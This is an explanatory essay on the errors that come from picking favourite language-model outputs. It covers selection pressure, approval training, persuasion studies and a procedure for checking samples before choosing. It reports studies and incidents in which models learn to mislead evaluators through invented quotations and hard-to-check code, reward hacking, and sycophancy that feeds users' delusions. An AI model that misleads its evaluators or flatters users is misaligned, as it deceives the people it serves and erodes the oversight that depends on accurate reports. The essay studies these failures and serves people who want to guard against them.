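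In brainstorming, the aim is to find something worth trying rather than to end up with a true claim, so an unlikely claim can be a good bet. Suppose that testing either of the two claims from the start takes five hours. The ordinary claim has a 0.75 probability of being true, and the surprising one about 0.14. If the ordinary claim would save 10 hours of work when true, testing it gains 2.5 hours on average. If the surprising claim would save 200 hours, testing it gains about 22 hours on average, although it will most likely turn out to be false. When both tests take the same time, the surprising claim is the better one to test if it would save more than 5.5 times as many hours when true.

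Testing several surprising claims further improves the odds of finding a true one. If someone tests ten independent claims, each with a 0.14 probability of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 78%. Researchers who choose only claims that already seem likely will seldom learn much from being right, which is a fair defence of the taste for surprise that the citation data may reflect.

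All of this assumes that the claims are then tested, and that the test is good. Suppose a check passes every true claim and 10% of false ones. Of the surprising claims that pass, 61% are true. If the check passes only 1% of false claims, the share is 94%. An ordinary claim that starts with a 0.75 probability of being true has a 97% probability after passing even the weaker check, so a curator who likes surprising samples needs stricter checks than one who doesn't.

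How strict a check can be depends on the field. Christiano thought recognising good work was much easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, much less so in fields that rest on complicated judgments, and somewhere in between in alignment. Wentworth replied that checking is easy only where a field has precise formulations of its main concepts, which alignment lacks. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is most optimistic about handing over research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and hopes that enough of it would help with conceptual research. A curator can test a surprising conjecture about prime numbers on a computer in minutes, so picking the strangest one does little harm. No such test exists for a surprising theory of consciousness, so the curator cannot improve on the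 0.14.

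## Picking from models trained on human approval

How far a curator can trust a convincing sample also depends on which model wrote it. Pre-training rewards a base model only for predicting the next token, so it does not favour errors that readers will overlook. Some of a base model's mistakes are subtle, and others are obvious, such as an argument that contradicts itself halfway through. Approval training makes outputs like these rarer when raters notice the error and mark them down, but more common when raters miss it and mark them up. The errors that survive are mostly ones that people miss, and a curator who reads the way the raters did will probably miss them too.

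Approval training can make a curator's selections less accurate even when it makes the model more accurate. Suppose a base model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 30 are visibly wrong, and 20 are wrong in ways that readers miss. The curator throws out the 30 visible errors, and 71% of the remaining 70 answers are right. Approval training then turns 15 of the visible errors into right answers and the other 15 into wrong answers that look right. The model now gets 65 answers right, but the curator finds nothing to throw out, so only 65% of the kept answers are right. Training would have to correct at least 22 of the 30 visible errors for the kept answers to be more accurate than before.

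The result resembles adversarial Goodhart, although nobody has to intend it.

### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training, in this case reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has this effect on real readers. They chose two tasks with known right answers. The reading task used the QuALITY dataset. Each item had a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers, and the model picked an answer and argued for it. The programming task used the APPS dataset. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

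The team started with two 7-billion-parameter models trained to imitate example answers, and trained them further with reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments on the same task and the other on votes in a chat arena. No large collection of human judgments existed for the programs, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and this reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts (correlation 0.59) almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another (0.63).

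Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and none of the judges knew whether an output came from the model before or after approval training. The table compares the two.

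| | Reading, reward from the same task | Reading, reward from chat votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong judgments, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after training | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 points in the first column and 18.3 in the last.

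These rates limit how strongly an evaluator's approval can support an answer. Even if evaluators had accepted every right answer, approval in the first column would have had a likelihood ratio of at most 2.4 before training and 1.5 after it. If an answer began with an even chance of being right, approval would raise that chance to at most 71% before training and 61% after it.

Nine of the ten programming evaluators and over 70% of the reading evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, but not because they had become careless. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), and the reading evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. Three minutes is not enough to read 5,000 tokens, so the reading evaluators must have relied heavily on the model's argument. Many curators do the same when they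 have no time to read a long source.

The outputs suggest why people missed the errors. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards it kept to one side and invented more plausible evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own few tests. In one case, its program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout let evaluators find the error easily.

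Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. On a subset of 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the approval-like rewards. These models' explanations in the reading task were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the reward caused the problem, because the training method was otherwise the same.

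Other researchers had used a model's internal activations to detect flawed programs with almost perfect accuracy when the model had been deliberately trained to write them. The same approach did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model.

### Doubts about the result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* After reviewing the code, they reported major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task. When they fixed the bugs in one of the three settings, they found no evidence for the original claims there. They still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

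One commenter on a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, relays Wen's defence that the setup was realistic, but finds it unconvincing. Another used an AI model to search the original code. The output listed truncated inputs and possible errors in the training algorithm, but the commenter had not checked these.

If the critics are right, the human judgments still show how people handled those hard-to-judge outputs, but the study no longer shows that ordinary approval training tends to produce them. The programming reward was a loose stand-in for approval, since passing two easy tests is a weak check on correctness and involves no human opinion. The models were also small by current standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the full study with stronger ones. The experiment shows that training a model on a weak enough reward can make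 its outputs harder to judge, but it gives little idea of how often this happens in practice.

### Selecting replies for persuasiveness

A much larger project checked how accurate models were when researchers made them more convincing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A model with web search then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

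One of the methods was best-of-n. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the language model generated at least 12 replies in one study and 20 in another, and the reward model chose which one to send. Choosing from 12 applies a selection pressure of about 1.6 nats per reply, which a patient person could match by reading all 12 and picking one. On open models that the team had trained only for general conversation, this selection increased persuasiveness by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

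| Change | Persuasiveness | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply (open models) | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | +0.26 points, within chance | +4.89 points |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 version | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

Picking reduced accuracy only slightly, and 81% of claims across all conditions were accurate. Other changes reduced accuracy more. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight strategies overall, cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that the team predicted would be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

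False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive in themselves. Telling one model to use fabricated information increased its inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but did not make it more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and the methods that made models produce more claims also tended to make those claims less accurate. A curator who prefers the sample with the most facts and figures may therefore be choosing one with more errors.

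In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in 18,978 conversations. They also measured the accuracy of the claims with an automated check. Accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

Their most useful result for a curator is that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained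 75%. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length and speed, the models' claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and they did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

Both projects told models to persuade, whereas a curator usually asks for information. Participants also saw one reply at a time, while a curator with several replies can notice where they disagree. But participants missed false claims because they heard more claims than they could check, and most readers of a long model answer have the same problem.

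### An update that users liked

Ratings from ordinary users can have similar effects on a commercial product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

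OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also notes that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

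The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It also did well on standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

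OpenAI's account of its own error gives no figures for how much each change contributed. The ratings had some value, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But user approval influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the release test was poorly suited to catching errors that users liked. A curator who tries two models on a few prompts and adopts the one with the more likeable answers is running a smaller version of the same test, which can favour the more agreeable model even if the curator later checks each sample carefully.

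### Training the next model on the picks

Curators can also shape future models if developers train on the curated outputs. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues give an example from image generation in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). Midjourney, an image generator, shows four images for each prompt, and the user can ask for a larger version of a favourite. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects these chosen images, and a developer could use it to train another model.

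Their mathematical model has a curator who sees $n$ samples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and keeps sample $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{s(x_k)}}{e^{s(x_1)} + \cdots + e^{s(x_n)}}$$

where $s(x)$ is a score for how much the curator likes $x$. The curator usually prefers higher scores but sometimes picks a lower one. The developer trains a new model only on the kept samples, the curator picks from the new model's outputs, and the cycle repeats. If $n$ is very large, each round multiplies a sample's probability by $e^{s(x)}$ and rescales the total to 1. After $t$ rounds,

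$$P_t(x) \propto P_0(x)\,e^{t\,s(x)}$$

where $P_0$ is the original model's distribution. This is the same distribution that reinforcement learning with a penalty would ideally reach, if the weight of the penalty were $1/t$. Repeated picking and retraining therefore does the work of approval training, although the developer never sees the scores or the rejected samples. Each extra round corresponds to a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model.

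Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the curator picks from two or more samples and there is a highest possible score, the average of $e^{s(x)}$ rises in every round until it reaches its maximum. The rise is at least proportional to the variance of $e^{s(x)}$, so it is fastest when the samples differ most. Eventually the model produces only outputs with the highest score the original model could reach.

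The proof shows that the process optimizes the curators' preferences, so its effect on accuracy depends on what they prefer. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a curator who sees one right and one wrong answer keeps the wrong one 60% of the time. With very many samples per pick, each round multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1.5. After five rounds 88% of the answers are wrong, and after ten rounds 98% are. If the curator instead keeps the right answer 60% of the time, 98% of the answers are right after ten rounds, though either preference is too slight to notice in a single choice.

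Mixing the original data into each round of training limits how far the model can move from that data. Let $c$ be the ratio of curated to original data in each round. If $c$ is less than $1/(n-1)$, the model's KL divergence from the original data never exceeds $-\log\bigl(1 - c(n-1)\bigr)$, however many rounds follow. With four samples per pick ($n = 4$) and one curated item for every ten original ones, the limit is 0.36 nats. The average of $e^{s(x)}$ still ends up higher than in the original data.

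Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the theory with small photographs in ten categories, using an image classifier as the curator. When the classifier gave higher scores to images that looked like aeroplanes, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. When it gave higher scores to images that it could classify confidently, some categories grew at the expense of others, although the score did not target any category. The categories stayed roughly balanced when two thirds of the training data were real photographs.

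None of these experiments used text, and the theory assumes that curators' tastes stay fixed and that each new model copies the picks exactly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets tastes change and includes a test with GPT-2, a small early language model. It names loss of diversity and drifting preferences as the main risks.

The persuasion study is a rough single-round comparison for text. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models on the most persuasive earlier conversations, the models became more accurate but not measurably more persuasive. Part of the training set came from GPT-4o, which may explain the gain in accuracy. One round of imitation with little selection may not change a model much, and the theory predicts large effects only after many rounds.

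### Better samples on average, with less variety

Approval training also has large benefits. It makes a model more likely to answer the question it is asked. It can make the answers more accurate, because people often prefer true answers, as Sharma and colleagues found when they studied responses to misconceptions. Developers can add rewards for correctness, which raised accuracy in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. For many questions, a single sample from an approval-trained model will be more accurate than one from the base model.

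The training that brings this improvement also makes models' outputs less varied. The commentary *Generative AI mode collapse* describes outputs that start to sound alike, though it offers observations rather than measurements. In its examples, models refuse to write unrhymed poems and can't generate random numbers. Raising the temperature then does little to restore variety, so drawing many samples and keeping the best becomes less effective.

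The persuasion experiments give indirect support. Picking replies with a reward model made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive, but models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the company-trained models may have produced more consistent replies, giving the reward model less to choose between. But those models were often more persuasive to begin with, so they may have had less room to improve.

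The bell-curve model shows when variety helps. Suppose a base model's accuracy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and approval training raises the average to 0.5 but halves the standard deviation. A curator whose appeal ratings correlate with accuracy at $r$ gets an expected accuracy of $rM_n$ from the best of $n$ base-model samples, and $0.5 + 0.5\,rM_n$ from the approval-trained model. The base model therefore gives the better pick on average when $M_n$ exceeds $1/r$. A perfect judge needs only four samples, while a curator with $r = 0.5$ needs 28. With fewer than 28, the weaker judge does better with the approval-trained model, because a curator must recognise the good samples to benefit from variety but not to benefit from a higher average.

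This fits Janus's preference for base models. In fiction, where appeal is the goal, the chooser is a nearly perfect judge and benefits from variety almost at once. Someone choosing explanations in an unfamiliar field would usually do better to start with the model that is more accurate on average, even if its samples are similar.

The calculation assumes that the curator judges both models equally well. Approval training may also hide errors, as it did in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. If the curator's correlation falls from 0.5 on base-model samples to 0.25 on approval-trained ones, the base model starts to give the better pick at seven samples instead of 28. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for the same curator on both kinds of model.

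## Repeated picking and the curator's own beliefs

A curator who writes with a language model usually chooses more than once. Each paragraph they keep becomes part of the prompt for the next, so small preferences build up within a single text. Over weeks, these preferences can also change what the curator believes about the subject or the model.

### How successive choices add up

For a text of several paragraphs, the two probabilities that selection pressure compares, the curator's and the model's, are both products, with one factor for every paragraph given the paragraphs before it. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

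$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_P\Bigl[D\bigl(P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x_t$ is paragraph $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ averages over the texts the curator might have built by then. If the five candidates differ, picking the best of them applies 0.81 nats regardless of the earlier text. Twenty such picks in a row therefore apply about 16 nats.

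| What the curator does | Paragraphs read | Selection pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best of 100 versions of one paragraph | 100 | 3.6 nats |
| Picks the best of 100 complete essays of 20 paragraphs | 2,000 | 3.6 nats |
| Picks the best of 2, for each of 20 paragraphs in turn | 40 | 3.9 nats |
| Picks the best of 5, for each of 20 paragraphs in turn | 100 | 16.2 nats |
| Picks the best of 12, for each of 20 paragraphs in turn | 240 | 31.4 nats |

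A curator would have to choose among about 29 million complete essays to apply 16.2 nats in one pick. Working paragraph by paragraph takes much less reading because a curator who gets a poor tenth paragraph can replace it and keep the nine good ones before it.

In the bell-curve model, if an essay's appeal is the sum of its paragraphs' appeal and the paragraphs vary independently, twenty best-of-5 picks produce an essay 5.2 standard deviations more appealing than the language model's average. Only about one unselected essay in ten million would be as appealing. Picking the best of 100 complete essays produces one 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between appeal and accuracy is 0.5, the essay picked paragraph by paragraph is 2.6 standard deviations more accurate than average, and a curator who judges accuracy by how much they like the essay overestimates its accuracy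 by another 2.6.

The running total passes 10 nats at the thirteenth paragraph. In OpenAI's experience, reinforcement learning began to do harm at roughly 10 nats, but the two figures are not directly comparable, so the essay has not necessarily passed its own peak. Reinforcement learning pushed a model towards the score of one fixed reward model, whereas a curator spreads 16 nats over twenty paragraphs, 0.81 on each, and may want something different from each one, such as a vivid opening and later a clear example.

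Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways unrelated to the score, which adds nats without affecting quality, while a tiny but well-aimed change can affect quality a great deal. Picking also overshoots in fewer nats than training does, so the comparison doesn't show when more picking starts to make an essay worse. The danger is probably greatest when a curator applies the same taste to every choice. Taking the deepest-sounding candidate twenty times, for example, pushes the text in the same direction each time.

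### Why an early error persists

Every new token depends on the text before it, so a premise that the curator keeps in the first paragraph affects the probabilities of everything after it. *Cyborgism* lists this among the weaknesses of base models, because the model treats a mistake in an answer as evidence that it is predicting the kind of text that contains mistakes. Chat models also shift as a conversation goes on. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Geng and colleagues in which models' responses to a moral dilemma, and their use of tools, changed substantially over ten rounds of discussion.

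More picking doesn't remove such an error, because picking can act only on differences between candidates. For example, suppose the first paragraph of an essay on the fall of an empire blames a drought that never happened, and the curator kept it because it was the most striking of five. From then on, most candidates differ in wording and detail but assume the drought, and only, say, one in twenty contradicts it.

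If the curator always took the first continuation, there would be a 62% chance of a contradiction in the next 19 paragraphs. A curator who reads five candidates for each paragraph and prefers any that fits the story would keep a contradiction only if all five contained one. The chance of that happening over the same 19 paragraphs is about 6 in a million. This curator reads 95 candidates in total. On average, nearly five of them say there was no drought, and the curator rejects them because they don't fit the story.

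Real curators are less single-minded, and some would stop at the first contradiction and look the matter up. But Janus deliberately filtered this way in the historical simulations. The simulations drifted into science fiction and horror, yet the personalities Janus had set up at the start survived, partly because Janus protected them "above almost anything else". A curator with the same habit would also preserve an invented drought.

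### The upgrade that had not happened

Janus gives the most detailed account of what long curation does to a curator, based on their own experience. In their first month or two on AI Dungeon, the outputs were chaotic, with occasional good passages. At about the time Janus began to view up to a dozen continuations at once, these scattered moments appeared to grow into "chains of insight that seemed to know no ceiling". Janus reports having been almost convinced at various points, wrongly, that the company had moved to a more powerful model or that the model was learning from their sessions.

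Selection alone could account for a good part of the change. When each retry took 15 seconds, Janus may often have settled for about the best of three. With a dozen continuations on screen, it was just as easy to pick the best of them all. In the bell-curve model, that raises the appeal of the average kept passage from 0.85 to 1.63 standard deviations above the language model's mean, and the pressure per choice from 0.43 to 1.57 nats. Someone who compared only the passages they had kept would see a clear jump in quality even though the language model had not changed.

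The prompts probably improved too. Each better paragraph became text for the model to continue, so later candidates may have been better before Janus chose among them. This is conjecture, though it relies on the same carry-over that makes mistakes persist. Janus kept no scores, so nobody can say how much each effect contributed.

Characters also began to explain how their world was being generated. One interrupted a fight scene to describe a "Loom Space" in which time branches and someone prunes the branches. Janus forked the story and nudged another character to ask more. In one of the resulting branches, the model generated an operating manual for the Loom. Janus felt that the manual put into words an idea Janus had already begun to form, and later built a real tool with that name.

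Janus thought the model could not have produced the idea without "the bits of selection I injected", which had been matching the story to Janus's thoughts choice by choice. But Janus was also puzzled at getting so much more out than had gone in. Janus had expected only some revelation shaped like the problem already on Janus's mind, not a manual.

If a model has an average of one nat of uncertainty about each token in a 100-token paragraph, random sampling supplies about 100 nats of information. Choosing one of twelve candidates supplies at most $\log 12$, or about 2.5 nats. That can be enough for the curator to set the direction of the text, but the rest comes from the model's predictions and from chance.

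### Whether only the human steers

The main text of *Cyborgism* describes the human in this partnership as "the only one steering", on the grounds that a base model only predicts how a text will continue and never pushes it towards a goal. Several readers disputed this. One, who admired the proposal, thought the description captured an important truth but was not always true, because steering also happens within the model's text-generation steps. This reader also pointed to simulated characters that appear to pursue goals, and asked how the balance between human and model would change as models improve.

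Another commenter objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person working this way is still in control. A further comment suggested that a failure would look less like a struggle between person and machine and more like goals emerging that neither had at the start.

The objection holds even if the model has no goals. The model's probabilities determine which candidates a curator can choose from. If nine candidates in ten treat a doubtful idea as settled, a curator with no view on it will keep the idea nine times in ten, and may remember having chosen it. Janus could constrain any feature of the text, but only so many at once, and the model's probabilities determined the rest. It is fair to say that the human steers the features they attend to, but a false assumption in a research idea is likely to be among the features they ignore.

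### How the curator comes to believe the result

Janus knew that the outputs were random draws and had picked them by hand, yet still came close to mistaking the best ones for the model's usual ability. This is one person's memory of a few months, but it suggests that knowing about selection is not enough to correct for it. Forgetting the rejected outputs probably makes this error worse. An ordinary chat window shows only the latest version of a regenerated reply, so curators can reread the version they kept but no longer see the ones they rejected. Nobody seems to have measured how many rejected samples curators remember, or how their estimate of a model changes when they count them.

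Curators also tend to work out what they were looking for after they have read the candidates. Janus almost always expected the purpose of a text to change during generation. This is part of the pleasure of fiction, but in research it makes success too easy. If each sample has a 5% chance of impressing the curator in any one way, such as with an apt analogy or a neat prediction, a curator who has decided beforehand to look for one of these will be impressed by at least one of five samples 23% of the time. If any of ten different qualities will do, the figure is 92%. The calculation assumes that the qualities are independent. The claim that curators shift their criteria like this is mostly conjecture, supported here by Janus's testimony.

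Curators can then mistake the effects of their own steering for the model's insight. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The participant pasted the message into many conversations, revising it along the way, and the chatbot eventually declared that the message had caused "emergent behavior". The participant's revisions and a model that continued the theme are enough to explain the logs. Another reader of *Cyborgism* describes a milder form, in which the barrier between one's own thoughts and the generated text disappears, much as a player stops noticing the game controller. Janus recognised the experience and had designed interfaces to encourage it.

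The philosophical paper *Folie à 1* takes this idea to its extreme, arguing that people who think they trust a language model are really trusting only themselves, and that the model's resemblance to an agent conceals this. The argument fits the participant with the pasted message better than it fits curation in general. Language models hold a great deal of information that their users lack, and Janus got a manual without asking for one, though Janus did supply the standard by which it seemed profound.

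Time invested may also strengthen a curator's attachment to an idea. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a guide for people who think they have made a discovery with a chatbot, warns that learning a theory is false can be a serious emotional blow after so much work. It also predicts that readers who get a critical assessment from a new model will want to show it to the one that helped them, which may talk them out of accepting the criticism. Effort could plausibly cause this attachment, but people who are already convinced also put in more hours. Similarly, Moore and colleagues found that romantic declarations and claims of chatbot sentience are much more common in longer conversations, but they note that such messages could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

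### False discoveries in long chats

In 2025 and 2026, a growing number of reports described people who had become certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, a support organisation. In one of the best-known cases, Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

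In *Folie à Machine* (2026), a therapist who writes as DaystarEld describes a childhood friend who runs his own business and inspects bridges for a city. Over nearly 5,000 pages of conversation with a chatbot he called Lux, the friend had built a theory meant to unify Newton, Einstein and quantum physics. He thought he was being careful. He had asked Lux to check for errors "hundreds of times", and found it reassuring that Lux readily admitted the mistakes he pointed out. His first project with Lux had been a protocol to keep its personality the same across conversations. If the protocol worked, it would also have carried the theory's assumptions into each check. DaystarEld tried to show him the problems with his methods and only partly succeeded.

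Picking the best of n samples explains little of this, since most people in a chat read one reply and answer it. Flattery, which models can learn from approval training, explains more. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. One of the 19 had discussed supposed new discoveries in mathematics and physics before trying to found a church. However, the researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, and had no ordinary conversations to compare them with. A language model labelled the messages, and its agreement with the researchers was moderate (0.57, against 0.61 among the researchers).

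Selection still enters a chat in less obvious ways. DaystarEld notes that users who dislike a model's criticism can rephrase the question, start again or switch to a less critical model. Each is a retry, and the user stops when the answer is agreeable. Users also choose which of a reply's ideas to pursue, and the rest of the conversation builds on those ideas.

Janus's case comes close to showing the effect of selection without approval training. The GPT-3 of 2020 had no approval training, and Janus selected heavily among its outputs. Janus developed a strong suspicion about the model, but it was temporary and did not become a settled belief in a false theory. This one case can't show that selection is the weaker influence, especially since Janus knew far more about the technology than most users do.

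Chandra and colleagues separate the effects of agreement and false statements more clearly, using a simulation. Their simulated user is unsure whether a claim is true and reasons perfectly from what she hears, but believes that the chatbot chooses its facts at random. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. When the chatbot always gives the evidence that most supports her opinion, inventing it if necessary, she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer in half of the conversations. A chatbot that invents evidence at random misleads her less often, so agreement does harm beyond that done by false statements.

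The most relevant version for curators is a chatbot that can report only true facts but chooses which ones. It misled the user less often than one that could lie, but it still misled her sometimes. In the simulation, any single fact favours the false answer 40% of the time. The chatbot has two facts to choose from, so when the user says she believes the false answer, it can find a true fact supporting it 64% of the time. She states each answer with a probability equal to her confidence in it, so the facts she hears still favour the truth on average while she is undecided. Once she is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, the average fact she hears pushes her further from the truth.

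A curator can produce the same effect without any flattery by the model. Someone who draws five true facts, each with a 40% chance of supporting a false theory, will find at least one supporting fact 92% of the time, and can keep it in good conscience because it is true. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who suspects the chatbot of bias and allows for it. This user was misled less often, but still sometimes. Brooks, too, came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but carried on. The curator has an advantage over both, because the other four facts were on the screen.

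## How to pick with less error

Seeing the rejected samples helps a curator only if they judge the samples by something other than appeal. In the procedure below, the curator starts with decisions that take almost no time, then reads the samples, and checks their facts before choosing. The time estimates are for ten samples with five factual sentences each, at 2.4 minutes to check a sentence.

| Step | What the curator does | Cost |
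|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes down what a good sample must do and what would rule it out | A few minutes |
| 2 | Fixes the number of samples and when to stop | None, but the batch may contain nothing usable |
| 3 | Checks accuracy, then chooses by appeal among the samples that pass | 2 hours for all ten |
| 4 | If that is too slow, checks the three most appealing samples | Up to 36 minutes |
| 5 | Asks someone who does not know the favourite to judge the finalists | The same checking time again |
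| 6 | Keeps every rejected sample | Almost none |
| 7 | Checks one sample chosen at random as well as the pick | 12 minutes |

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models against the web. They checked about 25 sentences an hour, and individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised accuracy to 80.6%.

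### Before reading

Writing the criterion before reading the samples can help, because a curator who writes it afterwards tends to describe the sample they already like. Splitting the criterion into separate questions may also help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites earlier work that recommends splitting to avoid the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every separate rating. Psychologists have documented this effect in people since 1920. In the paper's own tests of AI judges, asking about one criterion at a time or all at once made little difference to the conclusions, so the case for splitting rests mostly on the older research with people.

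Reviewers also need time to apply written criteria. Los Angeles court staff spend about four minutes checking each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, re-examined 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector. Law students with detailed written guidelines took 14 minutes per case and found that 4% had defects serious enough to prevent the ruling, and 32% had errors that the collector should have corrected first.

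The curator should limit the number of samples to what they can read with equal care. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who checked 60 AI-generated product adverts for mistakes. The reviewer found the product wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. These figures come from one person, and the later adverts may have been better, but the same reviewer showed no such decline on the same adverts when an AI judge's findings were on the screen.

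A curator who fixes the number of outputs in advance cannot keep redrawing until one appeals. The curator should also decide what to do if none passes, such as drawing one more batch and then giving up.

### Checking before choosing

Checking samples for accuracy before comparing their appeal keeps the curator from going easy on a favourite. It can also reduce errors, even when the check is imperfect. In the earlier example, half the samples are right and the wrong ones are on average 0.5 standard deviations more appealing, so the most appealing of ten samples is wrong 68% of the time. If a check passes every right sample and 10% of the wrong ones, whatever their appeal, five or six of the ten will usually pass, and the most appealing of these is wrong only about 14% of the time.

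A curator who searches using a sample's own wording tends to find pages that repeat its claim. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader that searches using only the question, so the answer cannot influence the evidence. A curator can do the same by looking up the main facts before reading any samples, then using the results to check the whole batch.

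When checking everything would take too long, the curator can rank the samples by appeal and check from the top down until one passes. Suppose the curator checks at most three samples, each with a one-in-three chance of being right, using the same check as before. The curator then keeps a right sample 65% of the time, a wrong one 13% of the time, and nothing 22% of the time, after about two checks on average. Keeping the top sample unchecked would give a wrong one 67% of the time.

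### A judge who does not know the favourite

People's judgments move towards what they have been shown. In the advert study, reviewers who could see the AI judge's findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while two reviewers who saw the same adverts without the findings marked 26% on average. One person reviewed the adverts both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without them.

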